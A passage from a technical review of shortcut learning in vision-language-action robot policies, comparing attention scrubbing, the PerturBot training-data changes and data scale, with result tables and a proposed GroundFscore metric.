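| SmolVLA | 10 | 73 | 62 | 74 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 26 | 50 | 44 |
| π0 | 0 | 48 | 70 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 28 | 66 | 45 |

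Scrubbing worked in only two of the three π0.5 training runs. In the third, the model still did the wrong task about 90% of the time. Gerigk and colleagues also chose w based partly on success in the swapped conditions, the practice Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out, so the reported gains may be too high.

A cruder alternative penalised all attention to the image. It did nearly as well as scrubbing for SmolVLA (67% success in the swapped test) but raised π0's success to only 3%. Like the generic penalties on sensitivity, it was less effective than targeting the nuisance.

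The experiments covered only pairs of tasks. In a larger set of tasks, the image often provides legitimate information about the task. If a person says "close it" and only a drawer is open, the robot has to use the image to work out what "it" means. Scrubbing could make that harder, though Gerigk and colleagues haven't tested this.

### PerturBot

In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) changed π0.5's training data in three ways. First, they inserted distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the path of the grasp, and kept the recorded action, which assumes that such objects are irrelevant. Second, they wrote more detailed instructions that made relevant facts explicit. Third, they added segments of random and failed movements, labelled with what the robot actually did. These segments broke the usual link between closing the gripper and lifting.

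The task was to put a named object in a named container, with 50 new layouts for each policy. Separate tests measured how often the robot reached for a distractor and how often it lifted an empty gripper after a failed grasp. The results are in percent:

| Training | Success | Reached for distractor | Lifted after empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42 | 68 | 82 |
| – with noise and dropout | 44 | 60 | 82 |
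| – with twice the demonstrations | 48 | 66 | 80 |
| – without the wrist camera | 26 | 12 | 88 |
| – with inserted distractors only | 52 | 36 | 80 |
| PerturBot, all three changes | 84 | 20 | 24 |

These controls are unusually thorough, since all versions used the same number of training steps and the same batch size. PerturBot's lead over doubling the demonstrations is about four standard errors, too large to be due to chance in the trials. The gains from single changes are much less certain with only 50 trials.

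Removing the wrist camera prevented most reaches for the distractor but also removed information the robot needed. Removing proprioception had helped π0 in a task where the cameras could replace it. Inserting distractors also helped only when the recorded action remained valid for the altered image. Placing them anywhere in the image, including in the path of the grasp, made the action invalid for some images and gave 40% success.

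Further tests varied the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000. Each doubling added about 6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 16 with PerturBot. PerturBot with 125 demonstrations matched ordinary fine-tuning with 1,000, although the 125 excludes the random and failed recordings. In a separate control, replacing those recordings with successful ones of equal length gave 46% success, compared with 56% for the random and failed recordings without the other two changes.

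### What scale can and cannot replace

The case for scale is still strong. Scores on LIBERO-Plus rose from 15.6% for OpenVLA to about 86% for π0.5 without a list of irrelevant features, although the two models also differ in architecture and training. Gerigk and colleagues found that pretraining on robot actions increased the influence of the instruction in both SmolVLA and π0. But DILL relied on a list of visual changes to ignore. Its benefit extended somewhat beyond that list. On a real robot with new shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, it succeeded 82.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% for plain behaviour cloning. However, it did badly on LIBERO-Plus when the instruction or the arm's starting position changed.

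A fixed constraint is also riskier in a model meant for thousands of tasks. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background pattern may be a nuisance in one setting and relevant in another. Slot-based features carry the same risk. Training on both kinds of task would let the model learn when the background matters.

But size alone doesn't prevent shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues tried replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model with others. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores, but the policy built on it had a low success rate and often took shortcuts. π0.5 had broad pretraining, but ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations of two LIBERO tasks still taught it a shortcut. It usually succeeded with the familiar viewpoints but always attempted the wrong task when the viewpoints were swapped.

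Collecting broad data also involves human judgment. Xing and colleagues point out that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and used datasets in which they held some factors fixed and systematically varied others. Developers who record the same task in many homes do so because they believe the home shouldn't determine the action. Unlike a built-in constraint, the recordings can also show where this belief is wrong.

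RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, offers a rough comparison of data and added structure. These are the success rates in scenes with randomised textures, lighting, clutter and table heights:

| Training method | Clean demonstrations only | Clean and randomised demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 46.0% | 76.8% |
| PerturBot | 58.2% | 81.9% |

Adding randomised demonstrations raised π0.5's score by 31 points. PerturBot's changes added 12 points without those demonstrations and 5 with them. Training on the relevant variation therefore helped more, but PerturBot's changes still helped when combined with it. The π0.5 scores come from another publication, so differences in the training recipe may explain part of PerturBot's lead. The training set with randomised demonstrations may also have contained more demonstrations overall.

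*ΔWAM* provides some evidence in the other direction. Its model, trained with more weight on errors in the directions that affect the action, slightly outscored π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus without large-scale pretraining on robot data. But the two models differ in too many other ways to show how much pretraining the weighting could replace.

A decisive experiment would use the same four combinations as the RoboTwin table, with one pretrained model, the same cameras and equal numbers of demonstrations and training steps. Every version would receive the same augmentation, unless augmentation is the constraint being tested. The time people spend labelling masks or recording failures would count towards the budget, because they could have spent it varying the scene. The experiment would also have to meet the earlier requirements for a fair test, including a well-tuned generic baseline.

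The tests should include tasks in which the supposedly irrelevant feature matters. Liu and colleagues' offline score, GroundFscore, measures something similar. For each policy, R is the size of its reaction to changes that shouldn't affect the action, and S is the share of the required reaction it shows to changes that should. The score is

2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores zero. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding shortcut failures on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.
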